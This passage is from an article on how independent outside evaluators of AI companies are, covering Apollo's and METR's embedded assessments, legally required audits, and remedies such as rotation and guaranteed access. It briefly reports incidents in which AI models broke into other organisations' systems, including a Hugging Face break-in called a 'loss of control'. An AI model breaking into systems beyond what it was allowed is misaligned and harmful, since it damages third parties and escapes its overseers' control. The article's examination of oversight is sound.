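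Apollo's terms show how OpenAI could influence the assessment. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In return, Apollo won the right to explain such limits in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. It lets readers know that evidence has been withheld, though they still can't judge that evidence.

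Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but other employees could become more guarded if they believe the two men's explanation, even if it is wrong.

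The assessments at OpenAI have barely begun, so it is too early to know whether they will produce unwelcome findings. METR has also been investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. This is a harder test of METR's independence because its donors have a stake in Anthropic.

### Audits required by law

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, which cannot remove its examiners, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it wants.

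Illinois SB 315 addresses this weakness by requiring developers of the most powerful models to undergo outside audits. In a typical compulsory audit, the law specifies what the auditor must check. The company hires and usually pays the auditor, who inspects records, questions staff and reports the result. The company can no longer refuse an audit, but it may still be able to choose a lenient auditor.

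Compulsory audits of frontier AI have little track record yet, so the best evidence comes from financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then banned audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The evaluators who object to side business with AI companies are asking for a similar rule.

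An audit is also only as demanding as its standard. If auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety policy, the company can make the audit easier to pass by writing a vague policy. And legislators may drop audit requirements to get a bill passed. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required annual audits, but the narrower 2025 law requires none.

Lawsuits can also force an unwilling company to hand over internal documents, as they did with the tobacco companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But disclosure usually comes years after the harm, and a company that settles may keep much of the material private.

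### Comparing the remedies

Pooled funds make an evaluator less dependent on any one funder. A board could collect money from companies, donors and governments and choose the evaluators itself. It would need sponsors with opposed interests, as the Health Effects Institute does. Pooling money would not secure evaluators' access to AI companies, however. METR already refuses money from these companies, and it still worried about whether they would invite outsiders again.

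Declaring interests is the easiest remedy. METR did this well in a note about its own judgment calls, telling readers how the report might be biased and not just who had paid for it. But declaring an incentive does not remove it, and few readers can work out how much to discount a technical finding because of it.

Rotating evaluators would reduce the incentive to please a company, since an evaluator who must leave after two years cannot extend the stay by being lenient. A successor might also find what the first evaluator missed. But METR and Redwood needed three visits to understand about a week of activity, and few organisations have the necessary skill. American law addresses a similar problem in accounting by requiring the lead auditor to change every five years, though the firm can stay. AI evaluation organisations could likewise rotate their team leaders, but a new leader would still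 work for an organisation that wanted to keep its access.

Prizes for refutation give competent people a reason to check dull results. Suppose a replication takes two weeks and has a one in ten chance of overturning a claim. A $20,000 prize is then worth $2,000 on average, or $1,000 a week, and nine researchers out of ten get nothing. It would be better to pay for the check itself and add a bonus for finding serious errors. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, does this for published papers, mostly in psychology so far. Such payments would work well for theorems, benchmarks and experiments on open models, which anyone can examine.

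The other remedies would not help a critic who is denied access to a company's models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. If the law guaranteed this, an evaluator could write a harsh report without fearing that companies would stop inviting it. Governments would have to decide who qualifies, and the White House's treatment of its own testing centre shows that they may abuse that power. More people would also have access to dangerous models and valuable secrets. Even so, guaranteed access is the only one of these remedies that removes the company's power to refuse.
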